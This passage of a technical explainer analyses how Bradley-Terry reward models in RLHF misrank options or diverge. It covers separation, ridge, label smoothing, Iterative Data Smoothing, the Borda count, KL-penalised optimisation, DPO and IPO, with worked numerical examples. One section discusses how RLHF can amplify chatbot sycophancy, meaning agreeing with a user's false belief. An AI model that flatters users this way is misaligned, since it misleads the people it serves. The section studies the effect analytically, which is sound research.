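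The method also has an adjustable reference point from which it measures each arm. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest the option that appears most often in the data. Here that is arm 2, which then receives no penalty. With more data, the confidence set shrinks and the penalties vanish, but the MLE at the set's centre still ranks arm 2 highest. A linear-programming method from Kim and colleagues' paper, which only requires the rewards to agree with each recorded preference, does choose arm 3.

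### Ridge penalties and imaginary games

A ridge penalty subtracts $\lambda\sum_a r_a^2$ from the log-likelihood instead of setting a hard limit. According to Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, the penalty gives finite estimates even when the data are separated or some arms have never been compared. Every norm bound that binds gives the same estimate as some ridge penalty, so ridge can make the same mistake. If the greedy evaluator compares arms 1 and 2 99 times and arms 2 and 3 once, arm 2 ranks first whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.16.

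Unlike a fixed bound, ridge with a fixed $\lambda$ eventually gives the right ranking as comparisons accumulate, because the threshold rises. With ten times as many comparisons of each pair, it is about 1.6. This advantage disappears if the analyst applies the penalty to the average log-likelihood, because the penalty then grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

In the thousand-to-one example from *Iterative Data Smoothing*, the annotator follows BTL and arm 1 is truly best. When arm 3 wins its single comparison with arm 1, the ridge penalty makes arm 3's infinite lead finite, but it puts arm 1 first only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.75.

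The first data set needs a $\lambda$ above 0.75 and the second needs one below 0.16. Both contain a single win by a little-tested arm over the apparent leader, which is a fluke in the first and reflects the evaluator's true preference in the second. A penalty strong enough to discount the fluke also discounts the real preference. The frequently compared pair can help distinguish the two cases, since the BTL annotator contradicts herself on about 27% of those comparisons and the greedy one never does. But consistency doesn't rule out BTL, because an annotator who follows it would also almost always choose the same arm when the two are far apart in reward.

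Glickman proposes a version of regularisation that is easier to interpret. The analyst adds $\delta$ imaginary wins and $\delta$ imaginary losses to every pair, so one real win and no losses gives a fitted win rate of $(1+\delta)/(1+2\delta)$. The analyst chooses $\delta$ by deciding what win rate a single win should imply. At $\delta = 1$, one win implies a rate of 67%, and a 5–0 record implies 86% instead of 100%.

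This makes the infinite estimate finite, but it treats a small number of comparisons as weak evidence whether or not the annotator is noisy. With $\delta=1$ and the greedy evaluator's 99 comparisons and 1, arm 2 leads arm 3 by 0.59, but with ten times as many comparisons (990 and 10), arm 3 leads by 1.61.

Regularisation can also change the ranking when all the estimates are finite. Glickman fitted all 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball regular season. The ordinary MLE puts Toronto above Philadelphia, at 0.347 to 0.344. Ridge, imaginary games between all pairs, and imaginary games against one opponent of fixed strength all put Philadelphia above Toronto. The gap is tiny in every fit, and Glickman's broad conclusions about the teams hold in all of them, but even a tiny gap can determine the choice of an optimiser that takes only the top-ranked option.

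### Stopping early

Stopping the optimiser early also keeps rewards finite. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one gradient step from equal rewards, the arms rank by wins minus losses. In their example, when arm 3 wins its only comparison, the typical scores are 461 for arm 1, −462 for arm 2 and 1 for arm 3, so arm 1, the best arm, ranks first. They give this as a reason why training a reward model for only one or two passes through the data works in practice.

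The greedy evaluator's 99 comparisons of one pair and 1 of another give arms 1, 2 and 3 scores of −99, 98 and 1, so arm 2 ranks first. Longer training helps here, because with a step size of 1 on the average log-likelihood, arm 3 overtakes arm 2 after roughly 260 steps. In the other example, longer training lets the fluke determine the ranking. Early stopping protects against sparse data but not against misspecification, so the best time to stop depends on which problem the analyst has.

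### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces each label of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$, as if a small fraction of the annotator's answers had gone the other way. For one pair with a unanimous record, the effect is the same as an observed preference rate of $1-\varepsilon$, so the fitted difference is

$$d=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon=0.05$ this is 2.94. The formula does not depend on the number of comparisons or the true size of the difference, so one win gives the same value as a thousand.

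That property fixes the three-arm example. Both gaps can reach 2.94 at once, so the rewards are $(-2.94,\ 0,\ 2.94)$ at any sampling ratio, and arm 3 comes first. But in the example with the fluke, arm 3 still ends up 2.94 above the truly best arm, so the error is finite instead of infinite but has the same sign. Smoothing also biases estimates that were sound without it. When the annotator follows BTL with a true difference of 1, smoothing at 5% lowers the long-run estimate to about 0.89.

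Label smoothing can fail under a greedy evaluator too, once there are four arms. Suppose she ranks the arms 4, 3, 2, 1 from best to worst. She often compares 3 with 2, 2 with 1, and 4 with 1, but rarely compares 4 with 3. The frequent pairs push arm 3 two steps above arm 1, to 5.89, and arm 4 only one step above it, to 2.94. If each frequent pair comes up more than about 11 times as often as the rare one, the smoothed fit ranks arm 3 above arm 4. The unsmoothed fit would rank all four arms correctly, even though its reward estimates diverge to infinity.

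### Iterative Data Smoothing

Zhu and colleagues designed Iterative Data Smoothing (IDS) to smooth some labels more than others. Each comparison $i$ has its own label $y_i$, which starts at 1 for the winner. At every step the algorithm updates the rewards using the current labels, then moves each label towards the model's prediction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\,\nabla\ell(\theta;y),\qquad y_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,y_i+\beta\,\sigma(r_{w_i}-r_{l_i}).$$

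Here $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. If a pair comes up often, its reward difference moves quickly and matches the observed preference rate before the labels have changed much. If a pair comes up rarely, its labels move towards one half before the reward difference has changed much, so the algorithm largely ignores the pair.

The theory covers a simplified version in which each pair has a single label. Let $m$ be the number of times the pair comes up and $p$ the rate at which one option wins. After training for a time $T$ with $\beta T \le \epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$, the error in the fitted rate is at most the larger of $2(1-e^{-\epsilon})$ and $\exp(-p(1-p)\,\alpha m T)$. With a greedy evaluator, $p=1$, so the second term equals 1 and the bound is trivial, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

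A short calculation shows what IDS does in a bandit. Take small steps, start from zero rewards, and write $x_i$ for the vector with 1 for the winner of comparison $i$, −1 for the loser and 0 elsewhere. Let $g_i$ be the label minus the model's prediction. The two updates become

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i g_i x_i,\qquad \frac{dy_i}{dt}=-\beta g_i.$$

Every movement in the rewards therefore mirrors a movement in the labels, and adding these up over time gives $r=\frac{\alpha}{\beta n}\sum_i(1-y_i)\,x_i$. Using this to eliminate the changing labels from the first equation leaves

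$$\frac{dr}{dt}=\alpha\,\nabla\ell(r)-\beta r,$$

where $\ell$ now uses the original labels. This is gradient ascent on the average log-likelihood with a ridge penalty of $\beta/(2\alpha)$.

IDS therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as ridge. It can discount a fluke in a rare comparison, but on the greedy evaluator's 99-to-1 data, it ranks arm 2 first whenever $\beta$ is more than about 0.3% of $\alpha$. With $\beta$ at a tenth of $\alpha$, the ratio in Zhu and colleagues' bandit experiment, the rewards settle at about $(-1.08,\ 1.01,\ 0.07)$. More data in the same proportions doesn't help, because the penalty applies to the average.

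The published experiments test the case that IDS handles well. In bandits with 10 and 20 arms and only 60 comparisons, ordinary MLE and pessimistic MLE overfitted, while the test loss of IDS fell until it converged. The policy trained on the IDS reward reached the best available reward, though the experiments used only one random seed.

They then trained language-model reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on prompts and responses from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Models trained with the ordinary loss began to overfit after one or two passes, while those trained with IDS continued to improve. When they optimised a chatbot against each reward model, the true reward fell after a few thousand steps with the ordinary model and kept rising with the IDS model.

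In the language-model experiments, a larger reward model supplied the preference labels according to BTL, so the choice model was correct by construction, as it was in the bandit experiments. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures they study to variance in the preference data and add that bias may also contribute. Their results support IDS as a remedy for sparse data, but their experiments did not test it under a wrong choice model.

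### Regularised reward models

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the same growth inside neural networks that score chatbot answers. These networks compute a reward as the dot product of their final internal vector and a vector of weights. During training with the BTL loss, the norm of the weight vector stayed close to 1, but the distance between the internal vectors for chosen and rejected answers kept growing and varied more and more across examples.

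One remedy penalizes the square of the average reward in each training batch. Reward models trained this way agreed better with a separate model that stood in for human judgement, including on unfamiliar prompts and on answers from unfamiliar chatbots. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on hard preference tests rose by more than 5%. A chatbot trained on the new reward gave 40% shorter answers and had a 7% higher win rate in an automated evaluation.

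These gains are useful, but the penalty does not solve the problem of separation. If every chosen answer has reward $t$ and every rejected one has reward $-t$, the average is zero for any $t$, so the penalty stays zero while the gap grows without limit. In a bandit, the penalty only fixes the arbitrary constant in the rewards. The gains must come from how neural networks share parameters across prompts, which the bandit examples leave out.

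A hinge loss, one of the alternatives that Hong and colleagues tested, would do better on the three-arm example. It falls to zero once the winner's reward leads by a set margin, so frequent pairs stop affecting the rewards and arm 3 ranks first. But it would also fit the fluke in the sparse-data example, because it makes no allowance for wrong labels.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) studies annotators who grade how much better one answer is than another. It proves that, without regularisation, the rewards and the thresholds between grades can grow together and make the loss arbitrarily low. In its experiments, penalising only the thresholds kept the rewards bounded too, because the loss ties the two together. This stabilises the scale of the rewards, but they can still rank answers in the wrong order.

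Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, take a Bayesian approach. Their model gives each pair a probability distribution over preference rates and pays a cost, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from a prior in which all rates are equally likely. They prove that the best fitted rate for a pair is

$$\frac{1+1/\lambda}{2+1/\lambda},$$

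which is below 1 for any positive weight. At $\lambda=0.1$ the rate is 11/12, or a reward difference of $\log 11\approx2.40$.

The paper presents this result as a guarantee against over-optimisation. But the formula is the same for every pair, whatever the true difference and however often the pair appears, so for the fitted difference it is equivalent to label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 1/12$. It keeps each difference finite and has the same problems with flukes and with the four-arm example.

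The prior does improve calibration, which is a separate benefit. The model receives sample preferences with each question, and the fraction favouring the opposite answer varies. With 32 samples, the average gap between that fraction and how often the model switched answers was 0.25 without the prior and 0.10 with a version of it that weakens as the number of samples grows.

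## Can the estimate stay finite and still rank actions wrongly?

When the data are not separated, the MLE is finite without any bound or penalty. It can still rank the worst arm first, and more data won't correct the ranking, because the estimate converges to the wrong value.

### Where the estimate settles

Let $p(a)$ be the true probability that the expert takes arm $a$, and $P_r(a)$ the softmax probability under rewards $r$. With unlimited demonstrations, the average log-likelihood per choice is

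$$\sum_a p(a)\log P_r(a) = -H(p) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,P_r), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,P_r)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{P_r(a)}.$$

The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on $r$, so maximising the likelihood means minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly $P_r$ predicts choices that follow $p$. The reward that minimises it, and so predicts the choices best, is called the pseudo-true reward. This is the true reward, up to the ambiguities described earlier, if the choice model is right, but it may not be what the person wants if the model is wrong.

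Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the matching result for comparisons. If $p_{ij}$ is the rate at which option $i$ beats option $j$, and $s_{ij}$ is that pair's share of the data, the BTL estimate approaches the rewards that minimise

$$\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big).$$

Each term is the divergence between two coin tosses, one with the real odds and one with the fitted odds. Pairs that come up more often get more weight.

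Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. They altered a set of preference rates so that no BTL model could match them, but kept the pseudo-true reward unchanged. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical distance between the learned reward and the pseudo-true reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted preference rates fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, whereas it fell to 2.8 points when the data followed BTL. The experiment confirms that the estimate converges to the pseudo-true reward, but it doesn't test whether the estimate ranks actions wrongly, because the pseudo-true reward was still the original reward.

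### A driver who misses the exit

KL divergence heavily penalises a model for giving near-zero probability to something that happens, and this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a driver chooses among eleven routes. One has no delay, nine have a one-minute delay, and one is a detour with a 30-minute delay. The driver cares only about delay, so a route with a delay of $x$ minutes has true reward $-x$. The driver takes the best route 88% of the time and misses the exit the other 12%, ending up on the detour.

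An analyst fits a softmax model with reward $\theta x$. The reward class is right, since $\theta=-1$ gives the true reward, and any other negative $\theta$ gives the same ranking with a different noise scale. As with the taxi drivers' features, the log-likelihood's slope per choice is the driver's average delay minus the fitted policy's. At $\theta=0$ the fitted policy uses all routes equally, so the slope is

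$$0.12\times 30-\frac{0+9\times1+30}{11}=3.6-\frac{39}{11}\approx 0.05.$$

The slope is positive and the log-likelihood is concave, so the maximum is at a positive $\theta$, about 0.0008. The fitted reward therefore rises with delay, and the detour ranks first.

| Route | Driver | Softmax with the true reward | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 88% | 23.2% | 9.07% |
| Each one-minute route | 0% | 8.5% | 9.07% |
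| 30-minute detour | 12% | almost 0% | 9.28% |

With the true reward, the softmax probability of the detour is about 2 in 100 trillion per trip. The driver takes it about once in eight trips, so the true reward has an average log-likelihood of −5.06 per trip, compared with −2.40 for a reward that treats all routes alike. Under softmax, mistakes that lose a lot of reward are much rarer than mistakes that lose little. How often this driver makes a mistake doesn't depend on how much reward it loses, so maximum likelihood fits the driver's choices with a reward under which the detour isn't bad.

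The ranking also depends on routes that the driver never uses. If there were eight one-minute routes instead of nine, the average delay at $\theta=0$ would be 3.8 minutes, the slope would be negative and the fit would rank the routes correctly. A slip rate of 11% instead of 12% would also correct the ranking.

### Why a perfect fit proves little

The best fit in this example predicts that the driver takes the fastest route 9% of the time, but the real figure is 88%. An analyst who checked would notice the problem and might give every route its own reward. The fastest route would then rank first, but the detour would rank second, because the driver never takes the one-minute routes and their fitted rewards fall without limit.

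A softmax model with a free reward for each arm can reproduce any policy that gives every arm positive probability, by setting $r_a=\log p(a)$. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about softmax policies in MDPs. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the expert chooses by softmax, or that the fitted rewards are the expert's own.

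An $\varepsilon$-greedy expert usually takes the best arm but with probability $\varepsilon$ picks an arm uniformly at random. With eleven routes and $\varepsilon=0.11$, such a driver takes the fastest route 90% of the time and each of the others 1%. A softmax model fits these probabilities exactly by giving the fastest route a reward $\log 90\approx4.50$ higher than every other route. The other routes all get the same reward, even if one is a minute slower than the fastest and another is 30 minutes slower.

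If the fastest route closes, the fitted reward gives no reason to avoid the detour. It also misranks gambles. An even chance of the fastest route or the detour has an expected delay of 15 minutes, yet its fitted reward is 2.25 higher than that of a guaranteed one-minute delay.

Misspecification is less likely to change which action ranks first than to change the order of the rest. When each arm has its own free reward, the best arm ranks first whenever the expert takes it more often than any other. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves more generally that, for many departures from softmax, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies, whereas a model that assumes a perfectly optimal expert is not robust to any misspecification. The first driver shows why the flexible reward matters. The fastest route was by far the most common choice, but the one-parameter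 fit still ranked the detour first.

### The majority winner can lose

With comparison data, even fitting a separate reward for each option doesn't guarantee that the best one ranks first. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner because it wins a majority vote against each of the others. But if all three pairs appear equally often, BTL ranks B first.

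To see why, set the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each reward to zero:

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\ne i}p_{ij}.$$

At the best fit, each option's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. Adding $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ to both totals makes the predicted one $f(r_i)$, where $f(t)=\sum_j\sigma(t-r_j)$ is the same increasing function for every option. The fitted rewards therefore rank the options by average win rate.

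The average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation above to Zermelo, who assumed that BTL was true. The ranking result holds whether or not BTL is true.

| Option | Average win rate | Majority votes won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 2 | 0.03 |
| B | 74% | 1 | 0.72 |
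| C | 25% | 0 | −0.75 |

The fitted model predicts that A beats B only 33% of the time, when the real rate is 51%. This error allows a closer fit to B's 99% win rate against C, although the model still predicts only 81%.

Whether B is the wrong answer depends on how the percentages arose. Suppose they come from one annotator who values A, B and C at 3, 2 and 1. C is the same answer as B but with an obvious mistake, so she nearly always prefers B to C. A is written so differently that she can barely compare it with either. Ranking B first is then an error, and a policy that picks B has a suboptimality of 1.

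The same percentages can come from a divided population in which everyone is consistent. Half the people rank the options A, B, C; 1% rank them A, C, B; and 49% rank them B, C, A. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their third at 0. The average values are then 1.02 for A, 1.48 for B and 0.50 for C, so B is best. If the people who rank A first instead value it at 4, its average rises to 2.04 and A is best. Halpern and colleagues point out that, with a logistic link or any other non-linear one, we cannot in general tell from preference rates which option has the highest average reward.

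The Borda count has been described as favouring compromise. It rewards options that do well against many rivals and marks down polarising ones, which some critics say gives bland answers an advantage. The case for A is that it beats B in a direct vote, and that B's lead depends entirely on C, which hardly anyone wants. If C is removed, BTL puts A ahead by $\log(51/49)\approx0.04$, although under Luce's axiom C should make no difference.

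How an analyst prepares the labels can also determine which option ranks first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. BTL then ranks options by how many majority votes they win (the Copeland rule), which puts A first. But with such labels, as with a greedy evaluator's, the rewards grow without limit unless something restrains them.

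Other scoring methods also produce conflicting rankings. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) compares several, including rank centrality. In this method, an imaginary judge repeatedly moves from one option to a rival, chosen in proportion to how often each rival beats the current option. An option's score is the share of time the judge spends on it. In the example, A scores 42%, B 36% and C 22%. If the judge instead compares the current option with a random rival at each step and moves only when the rival wins, B comes first with 54%.

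If the data followed BTL, all these methods would give the same order. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) proves that the second version of rank centrality can contradict the Borda count even when the preference rates are close to a BTL model.

### The order depends on which pairs are compared

The link with the Borda count depends on how the pairs are sampled. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the link for equal numbers of comparisons and notes that it may fail otherwise. If A and B are compared more than 24 times as often as each of the other pairs, BTL ranks A first.

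In RLHF, the two responses in a pair often come from the same chatbot. If it produces A, B and C with probabilities $\pi_A$, $\pi_B$ and $\pi_C$, BTL ranks each response by its win rate against a random response from the chatbot. A's win rate minus B's is

$$0.01\,(\pi_A+\pi_B)-0.48\,\pi_C,$$

which is positive when $\pi_C$ is below 1/49, or about 2%. If an update to the chatbot cuts the share of C from 5% to 1%, the fitted reward switches from B to A, although nobody's preferences have changed.

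*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports a similar switch using a survey question about buying electric vehicles. The paper estimates rewards for groups with different political leanings, then computes a Borda ranking of the possible answers. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others changed which one ranked first. The paper stresses that the problem persists even with unlimited data and complete coverage of the answers.

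Near-duplicates can have the same effect. A chatbot may produce dozens of paraphrases of one answer, and each paraphrase adds comparisons with that answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. It requires a measure of similarity between responses, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

A reward class that is too small can also make the ranking depend on how often each pair is compared, so this dependence doesn't prove that the choice model is wrong. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses worth 2, 3 and 1 to annotators who follow BTL exactly. The policy has a single parameter, which near the starting policy restricts the rewards to the form $(\alpha,-\alpha,0)$. Comparisons between responses 1 and 3 push $\alpha$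 up, and the other comparisons push it down. If responses 1 and 3 are compared more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other two pairs, the estimated $\alpha$ is positive, and response 1 ranks above response 2, the best one. A more flexible policy would fix this ranking, but more flexibility wouldn't help in the example with A, B and C, where the rewards are already unrestricted.

### When can BTL match the data?

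An analyst who knows the preference rates can check whether any BTL model fits them. Let $L_{ij}=\log\big(p_{ij}/(1-p_{ij})\big)$ be the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$. Because odds multiply along a chain under BTL, the log-odds around any triangle must cancel:

$$L_{ij}+L_{jk}+L_{ki}=0.$$

If every pair has been compared and the log-odds around every cycle of three options sum to zero, some set of rewards reproduces all the rates. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this sum to measure how far data depart from any scalar reward. In its example, annotators prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each two thirds of the time, so the sum is $3\log2\approx2.08$. If all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted rewards are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

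BTL can fail without a voting cycle like this one. In the example with A, B and C, the majority votes give a consistent order, but the sum is $\log99\approx4.60$.

Dong and colleagues also show that richer features can expose conflicts. In their example, a model given only one feature cannot distinguish responses 1 and 3, so it must predict 50% for that pair. Adding a second feature lets it distinguish all three responses, but the cycle still prevents an exact fit. In their experiments, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. With unlimited data, however, extra features could not worsen an unrestricted model's fit, because its predictions would not have to depend on them.

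Pukdee and colleagues describe a way of collecting data in which the winning response comes from one source and the losing response comes independently from another. The preference rates then always follow BTL exactly, and the fitted reward of a response $y$ is $\log\big(p_+(y)/p_-(y)\big)$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the first and second source produce it.

An engineer might build such a data set by labelling a strong chatbot's answers as winners and a weak one's as losers. The reward would then measure how characteristic an answer is of the strong chatbot. That measure may be useful, but it isn't anyone's preference, so a perfect fit is weak evidence here too. Pukdee and colleagues warn that BTL may be misspecified if the winner is an edited version of the loser, because the two are not independent.

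### A reversal with four responses

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) construct a case where misspecification reverses the sign of a bias. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Here, responses a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the mistake. The chatbot produces a, b, c and d with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the responses in each comparison are drawn with these probabilities.

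| Pair | Rate at which the first response wins | BTL prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a v b | 49.1% | 42.6% |
| a v c | 41.4% | 39.7% |
| a v d | 12.6% | 50.2% |
| b v c | 35.6% | 47.0% |
| b v d | 98.0% | 57.6% |
| c v d | 5.6% | 60.5% |

Shapira and colleagues measure the annotators' bias by the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one, which is 0.316 in favour of agreement. If BTL held, the average fitted reward would be 0.316 higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. Instead, the fitted rewards are −0.274, 0.024, 0.145 and −0.281, so the agreeing responses score 0.066 lower on average.

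The reversal depends on how one measures bias. The agreeing responses win only about 48% of the comparisons between the groups, so by win rate the annotators slightly favour correction, which matches the fitted reward. The average log-odds is positive because b beats d 98% of the time, and that one pair outweighs several pairs with milder preferences.

The fit's ranking of c and d is harder to defend. Annotators prefer d to c 94% of the time, yet the fit gives c the highest reward and d the lowest. Annotators compare c and d with b far more often than with each other, and they nearly always prefer b to d.

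The preferences are contrived because they form a cycle in which b beats d, d beats c and c beats b. Shapira and colleagues also prove that the sign cannot flip when the bias is large enough relative to the fitting error, but this condition is hard to meet when some rates are near 0 or 100%. In this example, the average log-odds would have to exceed about 8.8.

### Unanimous preferences

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, offers tests that don't require knowing the true reward. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) focuses on two of them. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward's ranking to match every majority vote whenever those votes contain no cycle.

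BTL fails the majority test in the example with A, B and C. It passes the Pareto test when each response's reward can be set independently and all pairs are equally common, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher average win rate. But BTL can fail the Pareto test when the reward is a function of features, as it is in practice. Ge and colleagues showed this for linear rewards in 2024.

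*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the failure to polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and to some small neural networks. In the polynomial construction, two thirds of the voters care only about one feature and one third only about another. Two responses are almost identical, but one is slightly better on both features, so everyone prefers it. The voters disagree about every other pair. Those disputed comparisons determine the shape of the fitted reward, which decreases in the direction that everyone agrees is an improvement. The unanimous comparison has little influence because the two responses are so close that ranking them wrongly hardly affects the loss.

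More balanced data can help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the differences between compared responses point in all directions equally often and have equal length. Even then, the reward can contradict majority votes. Few real data sets are likely to be this balanced, but engineers could bring them closer to it by choosing or reweighting pairs.

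Nasipuri and colleagues instead change the fitting method. They add a separate correction to each response's linear reward and find the smallest corrections that satisfy both tests. Corrections exist only for responses in the data, so only the linear part can score a new response. They therefore propose a second method that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a data set with labels from individual annotators, this method's linear reward violated the two tests 16% less often than a linear BTL fit.

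## What happens when a policy is optimised against such a reward?

RLHF trains the chatbot's policy on the fitted reward, with the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is usually the chatbot before this stage. The harm from a wrong reward therefore depends on how strongly the penalty limits changes to the policy.

### The policy that the penalty produces

For a single prompt, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

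$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $y$ runs over the possible responses, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta>0$ is the weight of the penalty. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. To prove it, take logarithms, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))+\beta\log Z$, and put this into $J$. What remains is

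$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero at $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative everywhere else.

Suppose a chatbot has two possible responses, a rare one with reference probability 1% and a common one with 99%, and $\beta=0.1$. If $d$ is the rare response's reward minus the common one's, the odds of the rare response after optimisation are $\exp(d/\beta)/99$.

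- Annotators who follow BTL and prefer the rare response 60% of the time have $d=\log1.5\approx0.41$, and its probability rises to 37%.
- A fitted difference of 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference, raises it to 99.6%.
- An infinite fitted difference raises it to 100%, whatever $\beta$ is.

The penalty stops working because it has a maximum. For policies that use only these two responses, it is largest when all the probability moves to the rare one, where it reaches $\beta\log100\approx0.46$ units of reward. A fitted reward difference that grows without limit eventually outweighs that maximum.

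If the true preference is 60%, the overshoot scores lower on the objective $J$ than no training at all. With the common response's reward set to zero, $J$ is 0.045 for the policy that gives the rare response 37% of the time, 0.004 for the reference policy and −0.055 for the policy that always gives the rare response.

A greedy evaluator can cause a much larger overshoot. The annotator from earlier values two answers at 0.6 and 0.5 and always picks the better one. If the policy initially gives the better answer with probability 1%, optimising against her true values should raise that to 2.7%. Because her labels are unanimous, the fitted reward difference is infinite, and the probability rises to 100%.

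An engineer could raise $\beta$ to compensate, but the right value would depend on how long the reward model had trained. With unanimous labels, the fitted difference was about 4.6 after 100 gradient steps and 13.8 after a million. Holding the rare response at 37% would take a $\beta$ of 1.1 after 100 steps and 3.4 after a million. Keeping the difference finite, as label smoothing does, is not enough either. At $\beta=0.1$ the rare response takes more than half the probability once the fitted difference passes 0.46, and label smoothing at 5% allows a difference of 2.94.

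When the fitted reward is finite but ranks responses wrongly, no $\beta$ corrects the order, because $\exp(r/\beta)$ always increases with $r$. In the earlier example, answer A beat both B and C by majority vote, but BTL gave B the highest reward, 0.72 compared with 0.03 for A. If the three answers start with equal probabilities, the optimised policy gives B a probability of 99.9% at $\beta=0.1$ and 58% at $\beta=1$, which is still twice A's.

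### DPO inherits the problem

DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it by reading the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards, so that each policy stands for the reward it would be optimal for. BTL uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term $\beta\log Z$ cancels. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, write

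$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},$$

which measures how far the policy has shifted from the loser towards the winner. The implied reward difference is $\beta h$, and the DPO loss for the pair is the negative BTL log-likelihood, $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$.

If one response wins every comparison, this loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, and $h$ is infinite only when the losing response's probability is zero. A larger $\beta$ means the policy has moved less when it reaches a given implied reward difference, but the end point is the same.

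Using the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ as the coefficient in DPO's loss also assumes a particular level of annotator noise. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, a 2026 paper, shows that if the annotators' noise scale is $s$, the coefficient should be $\beta/s$. The usual form sets $s=1$. If annotators are half as noisy as that, the usual form shifts the policy's log-ratios twice as far as it should for the chosen KL penalty.

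*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever the BTL loss has a finite minimiser, even if preferences don't follow BTL. Every reward corresponds to a policy with the same loss, so the best reward corresponds to the best policy. The result assumes that neither the reward nor the policy is restricted. Under those conditions, DPO also gives B a probability of 99.9% in the example above.

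"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" attributes the collapse under unanimous labels to the fact that log-odds have no upper limit. When BTL holds, RLHF and DPO both in effect maximise a response's average log-odds of winning, minus the KL penalty, so raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Small samples make this worse, because a response with a true win rate of 80% wins all of its first three comparisons about half the time.

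Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be less affected than DPO in practice because engineers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. This explanation is plausible, but in the two-response example underfitting would matter only if it kept the reward difference below about half a unit.

### IPO's finite target

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the average win rate itself, which cannot exceed 1. For each recorded preference it minimises the squared loss

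$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is their symbol for the weight of the KL penalty, called $\beta$ above, and has nothing to do with the softmax noise scale. The target comes from counting each comparison in both orders. With the winner first, the label is 1 and the target for $h$ is $1/\tau$. With the loser first, the label is 0 and the target is 0. The value of $h$ that best fits both is halfway between, at $1/(2\tau)$.

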